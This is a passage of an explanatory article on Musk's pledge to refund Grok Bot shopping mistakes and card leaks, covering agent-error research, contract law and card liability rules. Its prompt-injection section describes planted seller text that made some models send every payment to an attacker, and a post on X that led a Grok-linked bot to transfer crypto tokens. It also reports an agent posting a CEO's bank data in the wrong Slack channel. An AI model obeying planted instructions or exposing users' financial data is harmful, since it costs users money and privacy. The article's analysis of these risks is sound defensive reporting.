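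The rule also depends on somebody noticing a leak. Thieves may wait weeks before using a card number, and most cardholders have given the same number to dozens of shops, so they can seldom tell which copy leaked. SpaceX might not know either. Dent (2026) reported on 11 November, in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, that a flaw in Grok Build, the company's coding agent, had leaked sensitive data from thousands of users, including SpaceXSI itself. Dent does not mention cards, but the leak is a reason not to treat the company's word as proof.

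### The Shane Mac leak

On 7 October, eight days before Musk wrote the pledge, Ancell (2026) reported in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* that Grok Bot had exposed Shane Mac's bank balances and spending to his colleagues on Slack, a workplace chat service. Mac, the chief executive of the software company XMTP Labs, had connected the agent to his bank account.

Musk had encouraged people to do this. On 26 August, an X user was considering letting Grok Bot track spending, move money and pay bills from a bank account. Musk replied, "Try it out. If Grok Bot messes up, we will make you whole," according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Made a Wild Promise* (2026). Connecting a bank account became easier on 30 September, when Grok Bot added a link to Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts. The same update let colleagues share Bots, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot adds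 team workspaces, Plaid finance tools, and voice calls* (2026). It is unclear whether Mac used either feature.

The leak has two published explanations. Ancell's article attributes it to agents sharing one cloud computer, while RedUSERS reports that the Bot confused two Slack channels with similar names. Both could be true, because the shared computer could explain how a Bot that posts in Slack got the bank data, and the similar names could explain why it posted the data in the wrong channel. SpaceXSI says that each Bot's conversations are separate but that shared files, browser sessions, group messages and direct handoffs can carry information between Bots.

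This is a reconstruction, and the shared computer may have played no part. If Mac had given one Bot access to both the bank and Slack, that Bot could have made the mistake alone. It is also unknown whether Auto Review let the message through or Mac approved it without noticing the channel's name. An "Ask first" rule for Slack messages gives the user a chance to catch a wrong channel, but only if the approval card shows the channel clearly. A separate Bot for finances would not help much, because all the Bots use the same computer.

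Mac's case was a leak of personal data, not card details. Neither report mentions a card number, and nobody can pay with a bank balance or a list of past purchases. As far as is known, only people at his company saw the data. The case therefore doesn't contradict Musk's parenthetical remark if that remark refers only to cards.

The case is still relevant to card safety, because a Bot that posts a bank balance in the wrong channel could also post the details of a card saved in Vault, if it can see them. A card leak would be easier to fix than the leak of Mac's balance to his colleagues, because the bank can issue a new card number.

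### Wrong items in the basket

The press coverage of the pledge contains no documented case of Grok Bot buying the wrong thing. RedUSERS used Mac's leak as its example of the agent overstepping. Wrong purchases may still have gone unreported, since someone who receives trousers in the wrong size normally returns them without telling a journalist. Even a fairly high error rate might therefore produce few news stories.

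The September 2026 paper *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as shopping agents in 100 simulated trials each. On requests for several items, their success rates ranged from 30% to 67%.

The models failed in different ways. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B did too little and often ran out of turns before finishing. The newer Qwen3.5-35B achieved the customer's goal more often than any other model but tended to buy too much. If a customer wants three items and the agent buys those plus two others, it has found 100% of what the customer wanted, but only 60% of the basket is right. A test that checked only for the wanted items would count this as a success.

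Long requests are harder even when the agent handles each part well. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) gives agents a budget, coupons and a list of requirements for a whole basket. As the lists grew longer, the failure rate for a single requirement rose only from about 4.8% to 6.6%, but the share of baskets that met every requirement fell sharply.

A rough calculation shows why. If an agent meets each requirement 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets everything right in 77% of orders with five requirements and 46% of orders with fifteen. Musk's Lego order could easily have had fifteen, because each of its five items had to be a Star Wars set, suit young children and be fun. Real errors probably cluster in harder orders, so the share of perfect orders would be somewhat higher. Agents in the test had the most trouble with requirements that connect several products, such as a charger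 that has to fit the phone in the same basket, followed by quantities.

Another common error is trusting a product's title. *Shopping Companion* (2026) examined 69 shopping tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5 had failed. In 27 of them (39%), the main error was claiming a feature, such as "pet-safe", without checking for it on the product page. In seven others, the model made up a customer preference. These figures cover only failed tasks, so they do not show how often GPT-5 failed overall.

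Newer models still have this problem. *CARTBench* (2026), a test of shopping advice from November, found unsupported product claims in every model it covered, along with unjustified assurances that a product would suit the user. Users can check advice before they buy, but an agent that goes straight to the checkout may act on the same false claim.

Shopping agents also do worse when customers change their minds. In *RealWorldShop* (2026), scores dropped when the customer added a condition, rejected a suggestion or replaced an earlier preference. Agents also scored lower for whole shopping sessions than for individual replies. GPT-5 averaged 1.45 for replies and 1.20 for sessions, while general-purpose models averaged 1.08 and 0.80. A user who first asks Grok Bot for a blue jacket and then switches to green is therefore taking a greater risk than one who asks for green at the start.

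Some purchases stop halfway. *ClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday online tasks, describes a run in which the agent put a cleanser and a serum worth $46 in the basket and went to the checkout. The record ends while the agent is typing the street address. The shop's software sent a preliminary request with the address still blank, which triggered an automatic check, but a review of the run found no completed order. The customer loses time but no money in this kind of failure, so it should not count the same as a wrong order.

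Grading is a possible weakness in all such tests because researchers often use another AI model to judge the results. *EComAgentBench* (2026) checked its judge on cases in which the agent had found exactly the right product. The judge wrongly rejected at most one correct answer for each of seven models. Errors by the simulated customer also affected up to 6% of trials in the test of open-weight models, so the agents were not to blame for every failure.

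### Position, badges and first offers

An agent can also buy something that meets the request but is a poor choice. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to find out what influences an agent's choice. They assigned positions and badges to products at random and recorded almost 4,000 choices each by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the assignment was random, a product that sold better in the top row must have done so because of its position.

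Position had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when the product was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. The table starts from a product that an agent would choose 10% of the time and shows how its chances change.

| Change to the product's listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
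| The shop adds an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| The shop labels it as sponsored | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Its average rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Some of the models' preferences are sensible. All three preferred cheaper and better-rated products, and a shop's recommendation may contain real information. But for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price. A customer would be unlikely to want to pay twice as much because of where a product appeared on the page.

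Human shoppers also favour products at the top of the page and respond to badges. Allouah and colleagues did not test people in the same shop, so their results do not show that agents choose worse than humans. They found that agents had improved over time on simple tasks with one clearly best product.

Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. When also told to prioritise price, they became much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but some position bias remained. The bias also persisted when the models received a plain text list instead of a web page, so improving how they read screenshots would not remove it.

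In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues, mostly from Microsoft, simulated a market in which both customers and businesses use agents. It had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid for one.

The score for each purchase was *U* = *V* × *F* − *P*. *V* is what the order is worth to the customer, set at twice the average price of the requested items. *P* is the price paid, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it does not. For a meal that costs $10 on average, *V* is $20. If the agent buys a meal for $9, the customer gains $11 if it is the right one and loses $9 if it is not. The formula is harsh because it counts a meal missing one requested side dish as worthless, and it leaves out refunds.

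Some of the stronger models came close to the best possible result when they were given the three best-matching businesses, but they did worse when they had to search for themselves. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in this test, so it may be capable of better results. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

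All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took it. GPT-4.1 favoured it least, accepting the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%. Taking the first offer does no harm if later ones are no better, but an agent that does not compare them may miss a better one.

This result applies less directly to a purchase from Lego's website, which shows fixed prices and does not send competing offers. The nearest equivalent is an agent that buys the first acceptable product it sees without checking the next page or another shop. Musk promised that Grok would find the best deal online, and an agent that stops early would be less likely to find it.

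The two studies got different results on position bias. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a strong bias in the mock shop, but in the simulated market they chose almost evenly among three identical businesses in a search list. This may be because three names are easier to compare than a page of products, or because agents in the market could question each business before choosing. Position bias seems to depend on the setting as well as the model, so a percentage measured in one shop may not hold in another.

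### Sellers who write for the agent

Once sellers know what an agent responds to, they can change their listings to suit it. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description to make it more attractive to the buying agent, without inventing features. They ran 200 trials before the change and 200 after. On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

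Results varied widely around these averages. In three quarters of the combinations of product type and model, the new description had no statistically significant effect. In the rest, the gain was as high as 23.6 points, for an iPhone cover when Gemini did the buying. Rewriting a description honestly is ordinary marketing, but an agent this sensitive to wording may choose a worse product because its listing is better written.

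Bansal and colleagues tested AI models with simulated businesses, some of which claimed false credentials, invented satisfied customers or spread alarming stories about competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them. GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to mislead. The two open-weight models paid more to businesses that boasted of fake credentials or popularity, which are tactics that also work on people.

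### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is planted text meant to make an agent follow somebody else's instructions instead of the customer's request. This goes further than a false advertisement, which gives the agent a bad reason to choose a product. Developers can label the request as an instruction and the web page as data, but models have to learn to follow these labels and do not always do so.

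An attack costs the customer money only if the agent reads the planted text, follows it and can pay, and no other safeguard stops it. Developers can defend the user at each step. A separate filter can look for suspicious text, and training can make the model less likely to follow it. An approval step lets the user refuse the purchase, and a single-use card limits the possible loss.

In the simulated market, planted instructions often made GPT-4o and the two smaller open-weight models send every payment to the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was again almost unaffected, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was more vulnerable to stronger attempts than to milder ones. These agents read short business descriptions and did not operate a browser, where an attacker has more places to hide text.

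Anthropic has published attack success rates for agents that do operate a browser. In August 2025, when it began a trial of Claude as a Chrome extension, it reported that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% with them. In November 2025 it reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer protections. The tests were not identical, so the drop is not an exact measure of progress. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and newer attacks and models have appeared since.

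These rates apply only when an agent encounters an attack, and most shop pages contain none, so a low rate can reassure an individual shopper. But one malicious listing can reach many agents. At a success rate of 1%, a listing that 10,000 agents read would be expected to hijack about 100 of them, which can still be profitable for a thief.

An attack in May 2026, three months before Grok Bot's launch, involved Grok but not Grok Bot. An outsider's post on X led a payment bot to send 3 billion crypto tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. Nobody had stolen the wallet's private keys, the secret codes that authorise transfers. The payment bot already had the authority to send tokens, and it acted on the post.

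### What can one infer about Grok Bot?

None of these experiments tested Grok Bot, and SpaceXSI's FAQ gives no error rate for it. Constantin (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, that the agent can also use Claude Opus 5.5, so results for the Grok models alone would not be enough to establish its error rate. Allouah and colleagues found that updating a model could change which products it tended to select. Two customers who send Grok Bot the same request may therefore get different products and face different risks.

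The shopping experiments could overstate the risk, because many used smaller or older models than those available in October 2026, and a customer who reads Grok Bot's approval card may stop a mistake before the agent pays. The experiments could also understate the risk, because real shops have pop-ups, logins and sudden price changes that a simulation may leave out.

Even so, the broader reading of "never happened yet" is hard to accept. If Grok Bot made a mistake in only 1% of purchases, far less often than the agents in these tests, the chance of it making 500 purchases without a mistake would be below 1%. Musk could be right only if the agent had made very few purchases, was much more accurate than the tested agents, or if he did not count small errors that customers correct themselves.

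The narrower claim, that Grok Bot had never leaked a card, may well be true. Nobody has published evidence against it. But the experiments on choosing products do not test it, and Mac's case shows that the agent could send private financial data to the wrong people.

The risk of a wrong purchase also depends on the request. If a shopper specifies a product number, a quantity and a maximum price, the agent has little left to choose, so badges and page position should matter much less. Musk's request for the most fun Star Wars sets for young children left nearly everything to the agent, and it would be hard to say what counted as a mistake.

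## What exactly did Musk promise, and is SpaceX bound by it?

Musk made the pledge in a comment on a post by a customer who had booked a flight using a photo of a card and found it easy. "This works well," he wrote, and he promised that SpaceX would "make you whole" if the agent made a purchasing mistake or "leaks your card". In brackets he added that this had "never happened yet". Jornal 24 Horas embeds the post with its identification number, which shows it was posted at 05:57 UTC on 15 October, shortly before 1 a.m. in Texas and still 14 October in California.

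In the pledge's opening words, "This" refers to the customer's method, including sending a photo of the card, so SpaceX could hardly refuse a claim later by arguing that sending the photo was careless. Almost everything else in the pledge is open to argument.

### A mistake, a leak and being made whole

Some purchases are clearly mistakes, such as two white desk lamps for a customer who asked for one in black. It is less clear whether a poor price counts as a mistake. If the agent pays $60 for a kettle that another shop sells for $45, SpaceX could argue that nothing went wrong because the agent bought the right kettle. But Musk had said a few days earlier that Grok would find the best deal online, and by that standard the customer has lost $15. The customer would have a much stronger claim if they had set a $50 limit, because the agent would have broken an instruction.

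When the agent misunderstands a request, it may be unclear who is at fault. "Order more of the usual coffee" might mean the brand or the exact bag, and if the agent guesses wrong, SpaceX can blame the customer's wording. One sensible test would be whether a competent human assistant would have bought the same thing after reading the same message, but the pledge contains no test. A customer who tapped "Allow once" on a card showing the wrong item is arguably partly at fault, although Musk made no exception for approved purchases.

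"Leaks your card" most naturally describes the agent giving the card details to someone who should not have them, for instance by typing them into a fake shop. The phrase fits less well with a break-in at Cursor's servers or at the company whose model read the photo, though the cardholder would lose the same money.

Proving a leak could be harder than defining one. A person who sues for compensation normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss, which is difficult when dozens of shops hold the same card number. The defendant also holds much of the evidence, such as server logs. Someone who gives Grok Bot a card number they use nowhere else has a stronger case, because only a few companies could have leaked it.

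Lawyers use "make whole" for compensation that puts a person back where they were before the loss. For a wrong purchase, that would be the price and any return postage, less whatever the shop refunds, and the customer could not also keep the goods. For a leak, it ought to include later fraud, because a cardholder usually loses no money until somebody uses the leaked number. Musk did not spell this out, and Jornal 24 Horas noted that he had not explained whether SpaceX would return stolen money.

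Customers are less certain to recover knock-on losses. If a suit for a wedding arrives in the wrong size and the customer rents another for $120, a court might treat the rental as a foreseeable result of the mistake. American courts seldom award damages in contract cases for annoyance or time spent on the phone with a bank.

It is unclear which agents count as Grok Bot. Users can share Bots they have set up, and under SpaceXSI's *Third-party bot terms* (2026), in effect since 22 August, the company is "not responsible for any actions taken by this bot". A customer who installs a stranger's bargain-hunting Bot is still using SpaceX's product and would probably expect the pledge to apply.

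Musk's post omits the terms a company usually includes in a guarantee: how to claim, how much it will pay, how long the offer lasts and where it applies. It is therefore unclear whether the promise covers a customer in Brazil, a $20,000 order or a fraud that surfaces next year.

Claims would presumably go to customer support, which the company has rebuilt around Grok Bot, so Grok Bot may handle complaints about its own purchases. *How SpaceXSI is using Grok Bot to scale customer support* (SpaceXSI, 2026), published in September, reports a 175% increase in support tickets without any new hires, with some tickets resolved for as little as 20 to 30 cents.

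### The written terms

Cursor's undated *Grok Bot Terms* supplements a general agreement without naming the company that agreement is with. For a private customer, the agreement could be SpaceXSI's consumer terms or, since people sign in with a Cursor account, Cursor's own.

The supplement puts nearly all the risk of a bad purchase on the customer, who is "solely responsible for charges, commitments, communications, and other consequences" of actions they authorised or initiated. A passage in capitals extends this to everything the agent does, intended or not. The exception is loss the provider directly caused through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and an ordinary wrong order would be neither. Approvals and automated review are "aids only", and the provider accepts no liability for what they miss.

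Customers also agree to use "appropriate human review" before they permit financial transactions, so someone who lets the agent shop unsupervised, as Musk's posts encouraged, could be in breach. The permitted use is "internal business purposes", which fits poorly with buying Lego for children, but another clause provides for individuals who use the agent on their own behalf.

The consumer version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, also disclaims responsibility: "We are not responsible for User Content or Agentic Actions." It caps the company's liability at $100 or the amount the customer has paid it, whichever is greater, again with an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Suppose a customer who has paid $90 in subscription fees asks for a $900 laptop and gets the wrong one, which the shop won't take back. SpaceX would owe $900 under the pledge, but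 the customer could recover at most $100 under the cap, and the clause on the agent's actions is meant to reduce that to zero.

Other customers have different limits. The business version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) sets a general cap of twelve months' fees. Irish law applies to European consumers, who also keep the mandatory protections of their home country. SpaceXSI accepts responsibility to them for losses that it causes by breaching its terms or that were reasonably foreseeable when the contract began.

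These exclusions are normal in the industry. RedUSERS found that SpaceX, Meta and OpenAI all hold users responsible for what agents do on their behalf. Meta's agent, Muse, asks for confirmation before each transaction by default, but the user can give it permanent permission. OpenAI's general terms of December 2024 had a liability cap much like SpaceXSI's, set at the greater of $100 or the last twelve months' payments for the service. Taken at face value, Musk's pledge offered customers something that the main competitors' written terms did not.

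RedUSERS also reported that SpaceX did not confirm the pledge when asked. At that point the terms did not mention it, and Jornal 24 Horas knew of no payouts. The version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) in force on the day of the pledge dated from 12 October. The company replaced it 15 days later but did not add a refund scheme for the agent's purchases, and the Grok Bot supplement has none either. No claims page or paid claim has come to light since.

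SpaceXSI can also change the agreement, and a consumer accepts the new terms by continuing to use the service. The Grok Bot supplement is slightly more generous, since the provider must give reasonable notice of a change that is materially adverse to the customer. Musk's promise was never in the documents, so neither provision would stop him from withdrawing it.

### Why SpaceX might have to pay

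A promise to the public can become a contract with each person who acts on it. The best-known case is *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (English Court of Appeal, 1892). The company had advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its inhaler three times a day for two weeks, and said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill used the inhaler as directed, caught influenza and won her £100. The judges held that the advertisement was an offer and that she had accepted it by using the inhaler, without having to notify the company first.

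Musk's post has much the same structure, naming a product, an event and what the company will do if the event occurs. A user could accept by reading the post and then letting Grok Bot buy something. The user had no duty to do this, and SpaceX plainly wanted it. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company also objected that its advertisement had no time limit. The judges looked for a reasonable meaning and enforced the promise, and a court could deal with some of the gaps in Musk's post the same way.

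This argument covers fewer people than the pledge seems to. Under American contract law, a person generally can't accept an offer they don't know about. So the argument doesn't help a customer whose agent bought the wrong item on 12 October, or one who first heard of the pledge after the mistake.

If there was no contract, a user might still invoke promissory estoppel, the rule that a court can enforce a promise when someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. A person who refused to give the agent a card until they read the post would fit this rule well. Texas courts generally limit the award to what the person lost by relying on the promise, which for a wrong purchase is close to what "make you whole" means.

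Musk's use of his personal account probably would not release SpaceX from the promise. A chief executive normally has authority to make ordinary commercial commitments, such as a promise to refund customers. Even if SpaceX had secretly forbidden the promise, the doctrine of apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe that someone can speak for a company because of how the company presents that person. Musk also made a similar promise about connected bank accounts in August, which makes the October post harder to dismiss as a slip.

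Consumer law provides another route. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against advertising that misleads consumers about something important to their decision, but consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves. They can sue under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. A standard click-through clause will not normally waive their rights under the Texas act, because the consumer must sign the waiver and have a lawyer. To prove deception in a Texas court, however, a customer would need to show more than a broken promise, for example that SpaceX never intended to pay.

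### Why it might not

SpaceX's lawyers would probably argue first that the post is too vague. In its advertisement, the Smoke Ball company promised a fixed sum and stated how to use the product. Musk gave no sum and no conditions, and a court cannot enforce a promise if it cannot work out what the parties agreed. This objection is strong for claims about poor prices and lost time, but much weaker for two white lamps, because the receipt shows what the customer lost.

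They could also cite *Leonard v PepsiCo*, a 1999 decision by a federal court in New York. A television commercial for Pepsi's loyalty scheme showed a Harrier fighter jet with the caption "7,000,000 Pepsi Points". John Leonard found that he could buy points for ten cents each, sent a cheque for about $700,000 and demanded the jet, which was worth about $23 million. The court ruled that the commercial was not an offer, partly because it left the details to a catalogue that did not include the jet. It also ruled that no reasonable person would have taken the commercial seriously.

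The Pepsi comparison helps SpaceX less than it may seem to. Companies routinely refund customers, so Musk's promise is more plausible than a fighter jet offered for soft-drink points, and nothing in his post suggests a joke. Unlike Pepsi's ad, the post also didn't refer readers to another document for the details.

A related defence is puffery, exaggerated praise that the law does not expect buyers to rely on. It worked for Musk in 2024, when another federal judge in New York dismissed a suit by investors over his posts about the cryptocurrency Dogecoin, calling the statements "aspirational and puffery". A statement that a named company will compensate a customer for a specific kind of loss is much more concrete than "This works well", which could be puffery.

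The written terms are probably SpaceX's best defence. The consumer terms of 27 October exclude from the agreement "any statements or comments made between you and any of our employees or representatives". A claimant could reply that a public post is not a comment "between" the customer and anyone. They could also argue that Musk made the promise for SpaceX, whereas the terms are a contract with its subsidiary, SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. The second argument would not remove the liability cap, which also covers the subsidiary's parent companies.

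A clause of this kind mainly covers what people said before or while they made the contract, and a later promise can sometimes change an earlier agreement. If the consumer terms apply, a customer who bought on 20 October did so after the pledge and before the new terms. By 10 November, a continuing user had accepted an agreement that was newer than the pledge and did not contain it. The earlier customer therefore has a better case than the later one, although Musk promised both the same thing.

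All these clauses apply only if the customer agreed to them. On 22 October, Judge Noël Wise in California refused to send a dispute over SuperGrok subscriptions to arbitration. The customer, Devin Rose, had opened a free Grok account in March 2025, and the judge found that the sign-up page's notice about the terms was not reasonably conspicuous, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). The judge did not decide whether the company had broken consumer law, as Tech Times UK's *Grok Sued for $100 Million Over 9-Step Subscription Cancelation* (2026) also noted.

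The ruling concerned one version of one sign-up page, and Grok Bot users sign in through Cursor, where the notice may be clearer. But the ruling does show that SpaceX cannot rely on its terms alone, because a court would first look at the screen where the customer supposedly accepted them.

On balance, a customer who read the post, gave a clear instruction and received the wrong item within the next twelve days has a respectable case. Claims over later purchases, ambiguous requests or leaks of uncertain origin are weaker. Few people are likely to sue, however, because it would cost more than most shopping mistakes. The consumer terms require Americans to sue in Tarrant or Wichita County, Texas, and to give up the right to join a class action, which is how people with small losses usually share the cost of a lawyer. In practice, what customers recover will therefore depend on what SpaceX chooses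 to pay.

### What the pledge could cost

SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told analysts on 20 October that Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users earlier that month, twice as many as in September (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*). She did not say how many purchases the agent had made. Businesses, the fastest-growing group of users, used the agent for work such as IT, sales and engineering, so many users may never have bought anything with it.

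The rates and payments in this table are invented. They only show how the cost would change under different assumptions if each active shopper made one purchase a week.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 800,000 users who shop in a given week | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Purchases per week | 40,000 | 80,000 | 400,000 |
| Share of purchases that lead to a valid claim | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
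| Average payment | $30 | $50 | $100 |
| Cost per year | $312,000 | $4.2 million | $104 million |

SpaceX's AI division made an operating profit of $431 million on revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter. The middle case would take about 0.25% of that profit, and the high case about 6%. These figures show what SpaceX can afford, but they don't show what Grok Bot earns, because much of the division's revenue growth came from renting data centres to Anthropic and Google.

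False claims could raise the cost. A customer who regrets buying a jacket can say that the agent misunderstood, and checking a $50 claim properly may cost more than paying it. For this reason alone, a real scheme would probably need a limit per customer.

Wrong purchases happen one at a time, so SpaceX can watch the total and change its policy, but a single break-in could expose every stored card at once. If a quarter of the users had a card on file and each lost $200 that no bank refunded, SpaceX would owe $40 million. Those numbers are also hypothetical, and banks would normally absorb much of the fraud.

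On 1 November a user asked Musk to reset a usage allowance that had run out four days early, and he replied, "The cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue." He was talking about the computing that an agent needs for its many steps, not about refunds. But each extra purchase uses more computing and, if SpaceX honours the pledge, adds another possible claim, while bringing in no extra revenue from a shopper on a fixed subscription.

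## Who bears the loss if there is no pledge?

A customer who cannot rely on Musk's promise has to fall back on card law, contract law and the shop's return policy. In the United States, these protect customers much better against theft than against mistakes by their own agents. If a stranger steals a card number and uses it, the bank or the shop normally takes the loss. If Grok Bot orders the wrong thing, the charge is probably valid, and the customer's best hope is usually to return the goods.

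### How much a thief can cost the cardholder

The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, according to the text on GovInfo, the US government's publishing service. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the detailed rules, known as Regulation Z. Under *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a charge is unauthorised if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card and the cardholder got no benefit from it.

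After a leak, the cardholder should not owe even the $50. A bank can charge it only if the buyer presented the card or some other means of identification. Under the comments, a thief who orders online with just the card number has not done so, even if the thief also has the expiry date and security code, all of which a card photo would reveal.

Debit cards come under Regulation E, which is less generous. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, part of the government's online code of regulations, sets three levels of liability:

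- A customer who tells the bank within two business days of discovering the loss or theft of a card owes at most $50.
- A customer who takes longer can owe up to $500.
- A customer who does not report a theft within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it can owe an unlimited amount for later thefts that a report would have prevented.

Suppose a thief takes $200 in the two days after the owner notices that a debit card is missing, then another $300 before the owner calls the bank. The owner owes $50 of the $200. If the bank can show that an earlier call would have prevented the later thefts, the owner also owes the full $300, for a total of $350.

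The first two levels refer to the "loss or theft" of the card or another means of access, so they may not apply when a thief has copied the card's number but the owner still has the card. If they don't, a customer who reports the fraud within the 60 days owes nothing.

A customer who sends a card photo to a chat keeps these protections. The official comments on Regulation E forbid banks to increase a customer's liability because of negligence, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. The limit on credit card liability has no exception for carelessness either. Visa and Mastercard also promise US cardholders zero liability for most fraud. But Mastercard requires cardholders to take reasonable care of the card, so a bank might cite the photo against a customer who relies on Mastercard's promise.

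### Did the customer authorise the purchase?

None of these limits applies to a purchase that the customer authorised. Under the CFPB's comments on both regulations, a cardholder who gives the card to a relative or co-worker has to pay even if that person spends more than the cardholder allowed. For debit cards, the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* describes the cardholder as "fully liable". The exception is a cardholder who has already told the bank that this person may no longer use the card.

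Someone who asks Grok Bot for a Friday flight and gets a Saturday one is in much the same position. To be sure of ending the agent's authority, the customer would have to notify the bank as well as delete the Bot, because deleting it does not alert the bank.

Several legal analyses apply the rule to AI agents this way. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the US law firm Goodwin, explains that the law presumes a debit payment is authorised if the consumer gave the agent the means to pay, even if the agent did something the consumer never intended. Goodwin considers apparent authority broad enough that it arguably has the same effect for credit cards. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026, told consumers that banks would hold them responsible for an agent's wrong purchase.

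A customer could argue that the rule about relatives and co-workers doesn't cover software. The exception in Regulation E, as published by eCFR, concerns a "person" to whom the consumer gave the card, and Grok Bot is not a person. But a bank would have two good replies, and the charge would be authorised under either. One is that the customer gave the card to SpaceX, and both regulations count companies as persons. The other is that Grok Bot is only a tool, so the customer made the purchase, much as if they had clicked on the wrong date themselves.

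The customer has a stronger case if they never asked the agent to buy anything. If a Bot whose only job is to sort email orders a sofa, it had no actual authority to do so. The bank could still argue that the cardholder's conduct gave the Bot apparent authority, if the purchase was on a credit card, or that the customer supplied the card details, if it was on a debit card. Both arguments are weaker if the customer entered the card for some other purpose, such as paying for a subscription.

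The burden of proof also favours customers, because both federal acts require the bank to prove that a payment was authorised. The bank may know what the agent spent but not what the customer asked for, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out. If the bank cannot obtain the chat, it may decide that a $40 dispute is not worth fighting. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warned that AI agents could "dramatically increase bank liability" under the debit card rules.

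### Should the agent's maker pay?

Some lawyers and officials think neither the customer nor the bank should bear the loss. At a banking conference in November, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) distinguishes permission to spend from permission to judge, which supports this view. A customer who lets an agent pay $400 for a flight has not necessarily agreed to whatever date it picks.

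There is a good economic argument for this approach. SpaceX can improve Grok Bot or add a check before payment, whereas a bank has no control over the agent and a customer has very little. If SpaceX had to pay for mistakes, it would have more reason to prevent them. It would probably pass some of the cost on through higher subscription prices, so careful customers would help pay for other people's vague requests. Under SpaceX's current written terms, the customer bears the loss.

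Consumer advocates want existing protections to cover agents. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) told members of Congress in August that consumer protection law applies whether or not a company uses AI, and asked them to monitor how it is applied to agents. The center (2025) had earlier proposed that the error rules for debit payments also cover a consumer's own mistakes, such as a wrong amount or recipient. That change might help if an agent paid the wrong person, but it would not obviously help if the agent bought an item in the wrong colour.

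Regulators have done little to settle the question. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies spent the year placing AI agents outside their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. In March, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked the CFPB to update Regulation E because its current wording would leave consumers unable to dispute an agent's wrong purchase. On 14 October, just before Musk made his pledge, Bramwell (2026) still called the legal protections "murky" in *Can You Get Your Money Back*.

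### Contracts made by "electronic agents"

The shop also has a contract with the customer, even though a program placed the order. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew of their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognises contracts made through electronic agents, if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. An order that Grok Bot places at a customer's request would normally meet that condition.

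The model law also lets an individual cancel a transaction if they made a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent and the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. For example, a buyer might type 10 instead of 1 on a shop's website, which then takes the order without showing a confirmation page. The buyer can cancel by telling the shop promptly, returning the goods as instructed and not using them. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms.

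The rule fits Grok Bot's mistakes poorly because it refers to an error "made by the individual", and here the agent made the error. A customer could argue that if the order counts as their own act, the mistake in it should too, but courts have not yet settled the point. Even if the customer won that argument, the basket page that most online shops show before payment would probably count as a chance to correct the order, although only the agent saw it.

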